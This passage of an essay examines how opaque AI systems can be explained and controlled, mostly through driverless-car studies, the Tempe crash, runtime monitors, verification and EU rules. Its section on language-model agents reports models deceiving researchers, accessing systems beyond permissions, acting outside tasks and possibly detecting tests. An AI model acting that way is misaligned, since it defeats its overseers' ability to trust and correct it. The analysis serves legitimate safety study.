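5. So anyone who cares about results has a reason to want explanations.

Buijsman reports a study by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They could then change their answers after receiving advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. With the advice, they were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% without it, even though they earned extra money for each correct answer. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

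This stubbornness, which Buijsman blames for the result, cannot fully explain it. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the system's, and they had changed their minds in 28% of disagreements regardless of who was right, they should have reached about 64% accuracy. Either the system did worse than usual on the reviews they saw, or they were more likely to change their minds when they had been right. The study shows that people can fail to benefit from an accurate adviser, but the drop of 1.6 points is weak evidence that the advice harmed them.

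People can also follow a system too readily. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applicants' data came from an international skills survey, whose tests provided the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had a system that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time and knew its accuracy. Those with the 85% system made less accurate assessments than those with the 75% system. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically.

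Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. A recruiter can make sure of the right decision by checking an application carefully, at a cost in effort of C. P is the probability that the applicant is good, given the system's recommendation. The recruiter checks only if the recommendation leaves enough doubt:

C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.1. If a system has a 12% chance of error on each application, recruiters check every one and make no mistakes. If a better system has an 8% chance of error, they check none and get 8% wrong. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they check, but the model shows how a better system can lead to worse decisions.

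The fourth premise has less support. Buijsman admits that showing people feature weights or counterfactuals has done little to improve their decisions. He argues that these explanations also failed to help people predict the system's outputs, so they probably gave little understanding. But in a few studies, explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check reduced over-reliance and improved results.

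Newer evidence is mixed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations improved people's decisions about when to follow an AI by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations apparently made people follow the AI more often, which helps only if the AI is usually right.

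That fits earlier findings, cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), that people tend to believe plausible explanations without checking their logic. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a supervisor may benefit more from the evidence, such as the video of a scene, than from a fluent sentence describing the scene.

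These studies provide little evidence about driverless taxis, which act without anyone having to accept their advice. The recruiters' system would have been right 85% of the time if it had made the decisions alone, however lazy the recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, therefore asks whether it can be better for the human to be inattentive. Buijsman concedes that results are no argument against an opaque system that still does better than the explainable alternative. Waymo's crash figures measure the results of its whole service, including any mistakes by remote staff.

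The studies do apply to test vehicles with a safety driver and to cars whose driver must be ready to take over. Dell'Acqua uses self-driving cars as an example of machines that work well enough for people to stop paying attention, sometimes with deadly results.

### Learning from the crash in Tempe

Accident investigators need an explanation of what a machine did, even if nobody was supervising it. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), the robot ethicist Alan Winfield writes that most people rely on machines they do not understand, trusting that if something goes wrong, engineers will know why and prevent a repeat. Winfield thinks neural networks undermine this trust because nobody can find out why they make a particular decision. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, he says it is unacceptable to tell an investigator or a judge after a serious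 crash, "We just don't understand why the car did that."

In the same article, the medical researcher Joel Dudley compares such systems to drugs, as London does, and worries less about opacity if clinical trials can show that a system is safe. Regulators can withdraw a harmful drug without knowing how it does harm, and a company can withdraw a car in the same way, but its engineers have to know what to change before they can put the car back on the road.

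On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. The table simplifies the record in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

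| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted movement | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane | None |
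| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The car's sensors had detected the woman early enough, but the software did not predict her path across the road. Each time her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would soon follow its lane. Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from the pedestrian's measured movement, and only if the label stayed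 the same.

Uber had also restricted the car's braking because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator at the start of this second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. The software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision that the hardest permitted braking could no longer prevent, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

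The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off when the software was driving. The two sets of radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h.

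The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver could have stopped in time. The NTSB found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

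Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which their training covered. Uber did not need better explanations of the classifier to discover that the software did not account for such pedestrians.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake to soften an unavoidable impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then replayed the crash data through a newer version of its software. Uber reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. The newer version also included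 other changes, so the replay does not show which changes made the difference.

This account relies on the labels, predictions and plans in the logs, and on the rules people had written for using them. It does not require knowing why the classifier kept changing its label. Investigators can therefore learn a lot from an accident even if one part of the system remains opaque, provided the system records what passes between its parts.

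Investigators could not have explained the crash in the same way if the car had used an end-to-end model. The logs might contain the camera images, the planned path and the brake commands, but no label that changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle" and no rule for discarding earlier positions. Investigators could still rerun the network on recordings edited to remove the bicycle, brighten the scene or move the woman to a crosswalk. They might find that the car would have braked if the woman had not had a bicycle. The bicycle would then be a real cause of the crash, but this finding would not identify a rule that engineers could correct.

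Uber's engineers could change the software so that it always kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, then check that the change worked for every label. The makers of an end-to-end model would have to retrain it, perhaps with thousands of images of people pushing bicycles at night. The retrained model might pass the replay and still miss someone pushing a wheelchair. The makers could keep part of the advantage by training the network to also output labels, but they would have to show that those labels affected its driving.

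Even if Uber's car had used an end-to-end model, investigators at Tempe would have found the operator's phone use, the disabled emergency braking and the poor supervision. Those findings include the probable cause. Winfield is right that "we don't know" is a bad answer, but investigators most need to know what people could have done differently. At Tempe, that mostly meant decisions by Uber and its operator. As driverless cars stop carrying operators, more of the important questions will be about the software.

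### What injured people are owed

An explanation that helps engineers may not help a victim's family. The NTSB, for example, does not assign blame, and American law bars anyone from using its accident reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

Buijsman draws on several philosophers who think people have a claim to explanations even if these do not improve results. Someone harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it and find out who is responsible. They can correct a wrong address or supply a missing document without knowing how a model works, but they need to know the model's reasoning to challenge it. Without an explanation, the system's user can blame the system, and its makers can say that nobody understands it.

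People also need to know how a system works so they can plan around it. If pedestrians in Tempe had known that Uber's test cars were not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, they could have kept out of the way.

Good results do not satisfy this claim. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines that the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. A nurse who asks why would not accept that leaving it there must have been right because the surgeon is so good. Likewise, Waymo's low crash rate does not explain to an injured cyclist why a car turned across the cycle lane.

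Yet Robbins opposes a general requirement that AI be explainable. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and not on who or what makes it. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but if she suddenly starts dancing, she need not give a reason. Where a decision does require an explanation, he sees a catch:

1. An explanation gives a person control over a decision only if that person can judge whether the reasons are acceptable.
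2. To judge this, the person must already know which reasons are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this can write those reasons into an ordinary program.
4. So there is no need for an opaque algorithm.

Suppose an algorithm refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A bank employee can reject this explanation only because she knows that neither fact should count. She also knows that debt, savings, income and rent should count, so Robbins would have the bank put these into a program with readable rules instead of using machine learning.

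The third step fails even for loans, because a bank can know that debt matters without knowing how much weight to give it. It fails more clearly for driving. Everyone knows that a person in the road is a good reason to brake, but nobody can write rules that reliably find a person among millions of pixels. People can also recognise a bad reason without a list of all the good ones. For example, an engineer who learns that a car slowed down because of the moon knows immediately that something is wrong.

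Robbins accepts that explanations can reveal new considerations. If a system for diagnosing a disease relied on a particular eye colour, researchers could test whether that colour really was a sign of the disease and, if so, add it to an ordinary program. This works for features that people can name and measure, but much less well for whatever a network uses to recognise a half-hidden cyclist.

Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. This rule works for a bank, which knows in advance that refusing a loan is such a decision. A car constantly adjusts its speed and steering, and usually nobody needs to know why. Often people learn which adjustment needed an explanation only after someone has been hurt. Applied strictly, the rule would keep all trained networks out of driving, including those that cause fewer injuries than human drivers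 do.

Buijsman proposes that people should be able to explain the decision, even if they can't explain the model that helped with it. He gives three examples:

- A system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors make the diagnosis and can explain it by the test results.
- In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, instead of two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the woman had further tests. This saved work and found more cancers.
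- An insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee assesses all the others without AI, so a person can explain every refusal.

In each case, an opaque system contributes but does not make the decision that people are most likely to challenge. A car cannot work like the sepsis system, because no one has time to review each use of the brakes. It can use part of the screening arrangement by letting either a trained network or a simple radar brake stop the car. The car would then fail to stop only if both failed, and engineers could explain the radar brake's failure from its rules. Volvo's emergency braking could have played a similar role in Tempe.

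The comparison is imperfect because a false alarm in screening leads to more tests, while a false alarm on the road can cause a crash. The van driver who hit the car that braked for a plastic bag would still want to know why it braked. If the network alone had triggered the stop, the radar brake's rules would not explain it.

As Kroll argues, people can always explain why they chose to put the car on the road. After the Tempe crash, Uber could explain why it had delayed emergency braking and switched off Volvo's system, and the victim's family could argue that both decisions were wrong. Suppose a company had thoroughly tested a car driven by an end-to-end network and given it a good backup, and the car still failed to stop for a pedestrian. The company could accept responsibility and pay compensation, but it might never be able to tell the pedestrian's family why the network didn't stop the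 car.

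## Keeping a machine to human goals without being able to explain it

An explanation after a crash is too late for the person the car hit, so people would rather stop a machine before it does harm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that stopping it in time gets harder once the machine works faster than its operators can react.

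Wiener's main example was a program that played draughts. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand every part of a machine they had built, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task.

Wiener compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. Likewise, an off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener also imagined a factory owner who programs his factory to make as many bottles as possible. By the time he learns he should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in, they must make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they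 really want.

His warning suggests an argument against using machines that nobody can explain:

1. To keep a machine to their goals, people must be able to correct it before it does serious harm.
2. To do that, they must notice in time that it is departing from those goals.
3. If nobody can explain the machine, people have only its behaviour to go by.
4. Its behaviour in tests may not show what it will do later.
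5. So people cannot reliably keep an unexplained machine to their goals.

The CW-Net test car, which kept stopping for a cyclist its planner was ignoring, illustrates the problem with relying on behaviour.

Even if a car explained every decision perfectly, a person could not correct it in time. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car travels 7.5 metres in half a second, and half a second is too short to read a sentence. Explanations are most useful before the car goes on the road, when engineers have time to study them. Once it is on the road, it needs some other means of correction.

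### A simple brake for an opaque driver

One way to do this is to add a second, much simpler program that can overrule the opaque one. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement, called Simplex, for control systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, describes how a high-performance but unverified controller runs the machine until it approaches an unsafe state, and then a simple, verified controller takes over. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only needs to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. In a car, it could be a program that can only brake.

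Suppose a car is travelling at v = 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor and the brakes take t = 0.5 s to respond, and the car then slows down at b = 6 m/s². To stop in time, it needs this much room:

v × t + v² / (2b) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The monitor must therefore brake once the gap falls below 26.25 metres. An engineer can check this distance on paper, and it does not depend on what the driving network does or why. If the road is so slippery that the car can only brake at 3 m/s², the required gap rises to 45 metres.

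Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed this idea into a general model for Mobileye. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives its formula for the safe distance behind another vehicle:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

As before, v, t and b are the speed, response time and braking of the car behind. Its maximum possible acceleration before it responds is a, while u is the speed of the vehicle in front and B is that vehicle's maximum braking. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula again gives 26.25 metres. If the driving network might still be accelerating the car at 2 m/s² when the monitor steps in, the distance rises to 29.1 metres. If the vehicle in front is also moving at 15 m/s and could brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 15 metres.

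Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a car would never cause an accident. This is a weaker guarantee than never being in one, since a car surrounded by other vehicles cannot prevent them from hitting it.

Such a monitor is a good answer to the argument from correction, because nobody has to notice a problem in time. But it prevents only the harm its designers specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mainly check for things like collisions and leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. Without such a check, a taxi could keep a safe distance from every other car and still take a passenger to the wrong hospital.

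### Measuring the gap

The calculation assumes that the gap is measured correctly. If the opaque network measures it, the monitor will act on the network's mistakes. Suppose the network overestimates every distance by 10%. The monitor then brakes when the real gap is 23.9 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 19 km/h. Engineers can correct for this by raising the threshold by 10%. But no threshold helps if the network fails to detect the obstacle, because the monitor has no gap to compare with the threshold.

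Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent systems detect every object. Their target is no more than one death in a billion hours. Two systems could together reach that rate if each failed once in about 32,000 hours and their failures were unrelated. By the 3/n rule, each would need about 95,000 hours of recorded driving without a failure to show this, close to the researchers' own estimate of roughly 100,000. However, the failures could be related, since the same thick fog could blind both a camera and a laser scanner.

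Another solution is to measure the gap with a method that people understand. The monitor that Bansal and colleagues use has a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a conventional program that groups the measured points into objects. From the geometry of the beams, engineers can prove that it will detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

height ≥ k × distance + c

The constants k and c depend on the scanner and the program. Suppose, with invented figures, that k is 0.02 and c is 10 cm. At 26.25 metres, the monitor is certain to detect anything taller than about 63 cm, which includes a standing child but not a person lying in the road. It is certain to detect a 40 cm obstacle only within 15 metres. With the same brakes, the car can stop in that distance only at about 39 km/h or less, so the proof also sets a speed limit.

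This monitor does not rely on the opaque network, but its guarantee is narrow. The monitor establishes only that an obstacle exists, not what it is, so the car may brake for a large plastic bag. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover people crossing the road, such as the woman in Tempe.

Bansal and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation. They recorded the commands an end-to-end driving network gave on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had failed to detect it. They ran each test ten times.

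| What controlled the car | Collisions with an obstacle in its lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The network and the lidar monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| The same, with the monitor also using the network's lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The basic monitor prevented every collision, but it kept stopping the car for obstacles that were not in the car's way, and each stop ended the run. The monitor did much better when it could use the network's estimate of where the lanes were and slow the car, rather than stop it, for obstacles in the next lane.

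Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified output. Bansal and colleagues prove that using unverified lane markings does not weaken the monitor's guarantee against missed obstacles, as long as the markings are correct. They treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent, but in their test one network produced both from the same sensors. Low sun might disrupt both, and their analysis shows that the monitor that uses lane markings can then be riskier than the basic one.

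### What a proof about a network covers

Engineers can also try to prove that the network itself satisfies a rule. They can check every entry in the ACAS Xu table, but they can't check every input to the networks that approximate it, because these accept any value within a range and so have infinitely many possible inputs. Earlier tests of the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a mistake in an untested encounter that falls between two of them.

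A proof is possible because each unit in these networks either passes on its result or outputs zero. Once it is settled which units pass on their results, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can easily check whether any input in a given range would break the rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that leaves most units undecided and considers the two cases separately only where it has to, which was often for about a tenth of the units. If the algorithm finds no input that breaks the rule, the rule holds for the entire range.

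The paper tested ten rules on the aircraft networks. The table shows seven of them, with two similar ones in a single row.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network scores "carry on" better than a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "carry on" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, broken by 35 |
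| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises carrying on (two rules) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network advises that again or carrying on | Broken by the 1 network tested |

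The proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. They are much stronger evidence than any number of simulated encounters, but only for the rules as written. Thirty-five networks broke the rule about the worst score, but the researchers decided this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. So people had written the wrong rule, which is the danger Wiener described. None of the rules covers whether the aircraft will collide, since that also depends on how both aircraft move.

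Verification programs have improved greatly since 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best program settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the contest, proving 1,982 rules and finding violations of 1,182. The largest network in the contest had 138 million adjustable numbers, compared with 13,000 for one of the aircraft networks. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

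For image networks, the rules are usually much weaker. A typical rule is that the network will give a particular photograph the same label if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2 steps out of 255. One network in the contest labelled 84% of its test pictures correctly. The best program proved that the network would still label 66% of them correctly after any such change, and ran out of time on another 7%.

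Each of those proofs covers one photograph and its near copies. A car maker would want to prove that the network detects every pedestrian, but would first have to define mathematically which images show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, which is why engineers trained a network.

To verify a whole vehicle that steers by camera, researchers must be able to analyse every part of the control loop. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes how earlier work therefore replaced the camera with a generative network that draws what the camera would see. One problem in the 2026 contest does this for a taxiing aircraft. The network draws the taxiway from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings, so the verification program works with those numbers instead of a whole image.

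*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) accounts for every image the generator might produce for a given position, but its proof covers only those images. If the generator never produces an image of a dog on the taxiway, the proof doesn't cover what the aircraft will do when a dog is there.

A valid proof may also not apply to the software in the vehicle. Verification programs calculate limits on the output that exact arithmetic would give, but real computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order and precision of the calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect these differences and change their behavior in response. The networks misled every verification program tested. An engineer is unlikely to build such a network by accident, but the experiment shows that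 software can pass a check and then act differently in use.

### Setting limits before the machine starts

People can also control a machine by deciding beforehand where, when and on what it may act. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends this kind of control for weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Critics of such weapons demand "meaningful human control", which some of them take to mean that a person must control each attack. Wood objects that this requirement would also rule out defences against incoming missiles, which must act without waiting for a person.

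In his main example, an anti-tank weapon recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon fires. Physical limits are simpler still, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot hit a city fifty miles away.

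Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. The anti-tank weapon can extend a commander's will even though nobody supervises it, because the commander has decided what it should destroy and under what conditions. People can hand over their will to a program that recommends targets even if they approve every strike, particularly if the recommendation comes before they have thought about the case. Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters accepted a good system's recommendations too readily supports this concern.

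The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a stricter condition, that people have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons. Wood objects with the example of a thermostat. He imagines setting it to suit himself and forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in a cold room. Wood argues that he still controls the thermostat, even though it does not respond to the colleague's needs, and that he is at fault.

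This account of responsibility is convincing, but it is a weaker answer to the argument from correction. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun, though in a criminally negligent way. A person can have this kind of control and still cause a disaster they never wanted, which is what Wiener was worried about.

Wood requires users to know a system well enough to predict roughly what it will do and to limit it accordingly. But the commander can plan around bulldozers only because someone found that the weapon confuses them with tanks. With an opaque network, people learn about such confusions mainly from tests, which may have missed some.

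Limits on place and range are more dependable because they work even if nobody knows what the network confuses. A weapon that cannot leave a stretch of empty desert will not hit a bulldozer, however badly it recognises them, because there are none there. A driverless taxi's operational design domain also restricts where it may go. Its makers can exclude snow and motorways, but they cannot exclude pedestrians, because the taxi is useful only where there are people it could hit.

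### Agents with open-ended tasks

People can at least state a car's most important limit in one line, but the tasks of language-model agents are much more varied. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its data storage bill, and the agent deletes the old backups. The agent has done what the company asked, much as Wiener's factory did, and there is no limit equivalent to the car's 26.25 metres that would have stopped it.

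The company could give the agent explicit rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a design in which people rank principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and a program picks the action that violates them least. The program depends on other components to identify which principles each action would violate. In the backups case, one of those components would have to recognise that the backups were the only copies. The car's monitor had the same problem when it relied on the network to measure the gap.

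Charisi and colleagues add that engineers can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, with one fairly clear interpretation. The company means "do not delete anything we will miss", but it can enforce only a rule such as "do not delete files less than a year old".

Permissions are easier to enforce. The program that carries out the agent's commands can block the agent from deleting files, spending money or connecting to the internet. Like the range of Wood's weapon, these limits apply whatever the agent's reasons are. But an agent that isn't allowed to delete anything may not be able to reduce the bill. Wiener saw a similar conflict in slavery, because the master wants the slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but no slave can be completely both.

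Permissions can also fail. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal tests of its hacking abilities. OpenAI responded in August 2026 by tightening network access, permissions and sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success.

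Agents have one advantage over cars because many of their actions can be delayed or undone. Wiener warned about machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene. The company can let the agent work on a copy of its files, or keep everything the agent deletes for 90 days. People then have weeks instead of half a second to notice a mistake. Neither measure helps once the agent has sent a message or revealed a secret. And an employee who approves 300 commands a day after glancing at each has handed over the decision in Wood's sense, however much time the company allows.

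Because limits on agents are hard to state, developers also need to know how a model tends to behave. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

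This case counts against the most pessimistic reading of the argument from correction. Before customers could use the model, the developer noticed that it was departing from the developer's goals. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone first had to explain how the model worked internally.

A model that passes such tests is harder to judge. It may behave well everywhere, or only in situations that resemble the tests. It might even detect that it is being tested, much as the networks built by Szász and colleagues detected the conditions in which they were running. The model's reasoning trace may reveal this, but the trace may not be faithful. Tests also have to come early enough, because a model used inside a company could do damage before the company decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some models that only its own staff use, specifically for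 the risk that a model might get round human oversight.

Some developers now also examine a model's internal activity before release. They may look for features that are active when the model deceives someone or recognises a test. This can expose problems that don't show in the model's answers. But interpretability researchers acknowledge that their methods capture only part of what a model computes, so, as with driving networks, finding no dangerous feature is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

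Developers of language models have also begun to adopt safety cases, which make it easier to see how much depends on each kind of evidence. Suppose the company's safety case claims that the storage agent will not cause a serious loss of data. If the agent can only move files into a folder that the company keeps for 90 days, engineers who know very little about the model can support most of that claim by checking the permissions and restoring some files as a test. If the agent can delete files permanently, the claim depends on the model's judgment about which files matter, and the company has to rely on tests, traces and a partial view of the model's internal activity.

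## What regulators have accepted in place of explanation

A software company can write a safety case for its storage agent and decide for itself whether the evidence is good enough. Makers of cars and aircraft have to convince an approval authority, which can read their documents and test their machines but cannot work out what a large trained network will do in every situation. European authorities have responded by restricting where a machine may operate, testing how the whole machine behaves and collecting reports once it is in use. They also ask manufacturers to explain the design, but the EU's main regulation on driverless vehicles does not require anyone to tell the people affected why a vehicle braked or turned on a particular occasion.

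### How the EU approves a driverless vehicle

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a car park. Eriksson argues that older vehicle rules are unsuited to certifying such vehicles, because nobody can fully inspect or verify their behaviour in a laboratory. In his analysis, the new regulation limits what can be approved, focuses testing on overall behaviour instead of the mechanisms of individual components, and extends testing to public roads and vehicles already on sale.

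The manufacturer sets the limits for conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and the type of road. The vehicle must detect when it is about to leave these conditions and then stop as safely as it can, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s². An authority that approves a shuttle for dry weather therefore needs to know that the shuttle will detect snow, but not how its network would drive in a snowstorm. The snow detector may itself be a trained network.

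Rules can be stricter when a system operates within narrow limits. Under the European Commission's 2026 amendment, a car that parks itself must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path. Testers place an object in the car's way behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The object represents the smallest person the system can detect, but the manufacturer specifies that size.

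On ordinary roads, the 2022 regulation accepts that some collisions are unavoidable. If another road user moves into the vehicle's lane, the vehicle must avoid a collision when the time available is at least:

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

TTC is the time until the two would collide if neither changed speed, and v is the difference between their speeds. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation assumes braking β of 6 m/s², a delay ρ of 0.1 seconds before emergency braking begins, and a further 0.3 seconds (τ) for the brakes to reach full force. If the vehicle is 50 km/h faster than a cyclist who swerves in front of it, the formula gives a TTC of 1.41 seconds, or a gap of about 20 metres. The rule applies only if the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before swerving. An inspector can test this with a dummy cyclist and a stopwatch, without knowing anything about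 the network.

The regulation has a test relevant to the van driver's complaint about the plastic bag. A driverless vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The van driver could therefore argue that the braking was a fault, whatever caused it. But the test does not mention bags, and a car that passes it with lids and branches might still brake too hard for a bag.

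The minimum list of tests has similar gaps in its coverage of people. It includes a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, but not a person pushing a bicycle, as the woman who died in Tempe was doing. The authority may add scenarios and choose the speeds and angles, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare a vehicle only for the tests. It may accept simulations for some scenarios, but not in place of the minimum physical tests.

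Manufacturers must also show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This is stricter than requiring a good average, because a taxi that prevented many crashes between cars but hit more cyclists than human drivers do would fail.

### What the manufacturer has to explain

The 2022 regulation does require written explanations. The manufacturer must explain the vehicle's functions and control strategies, outline the software architecture and describe how the system makes decisions. It must also list every input variable and describe how each affects the vehicle's behaviour.

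For a car with separate stages, such a list can be informative. It might state that the planner receives the distance to each object and brakes earlier as the distance shrinks. The maker of an end-to-end model could not describe what each pixel does. It could write that the front camera affects steering and braking, which is true but of little use. The regulation doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so a manufacturer could choose the least demanding version.

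The authority makes spot checks to establish that the argument for safety is "understandable and logical" and that the vehicle works as described. This standard applies to the argument, not the network, so a manufacturer could meet it by clearly explaining how a radar brake protects people from the mistakes of a network that nobody understands.

Some of the most sensitive analysis stays on the manufacturer's premises, where the authority can inspect it. The manufacturer must keep this material for ten years after it stops producing the vehicle, so officials can consult it after a crash. This protects trade secrets but also prevents outsiders from checking the argument the authority accepted.

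### Whether the public has become part of an experiment

After approval, the manufacturer must tell the authorities without delay about any collision that happened while the system was driving, if someone needed medical help, an airbag deployed or the damage exceeded a threshold. Every year it must also show that the vehicles perform as well as they did in the assessment, and report any safety-relevant scenarios that nobody had anticipated.

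Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties and risks. Instead, regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the market. He calls this a real-world experiment in which the public are the subjects and the laboratory keeps expanding. It may soon expand further, as 18 EU member states signed a declaration in June 2026 supporting large cross-border test areas for autonomous vehicles (European Commission, *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds*, 2026).

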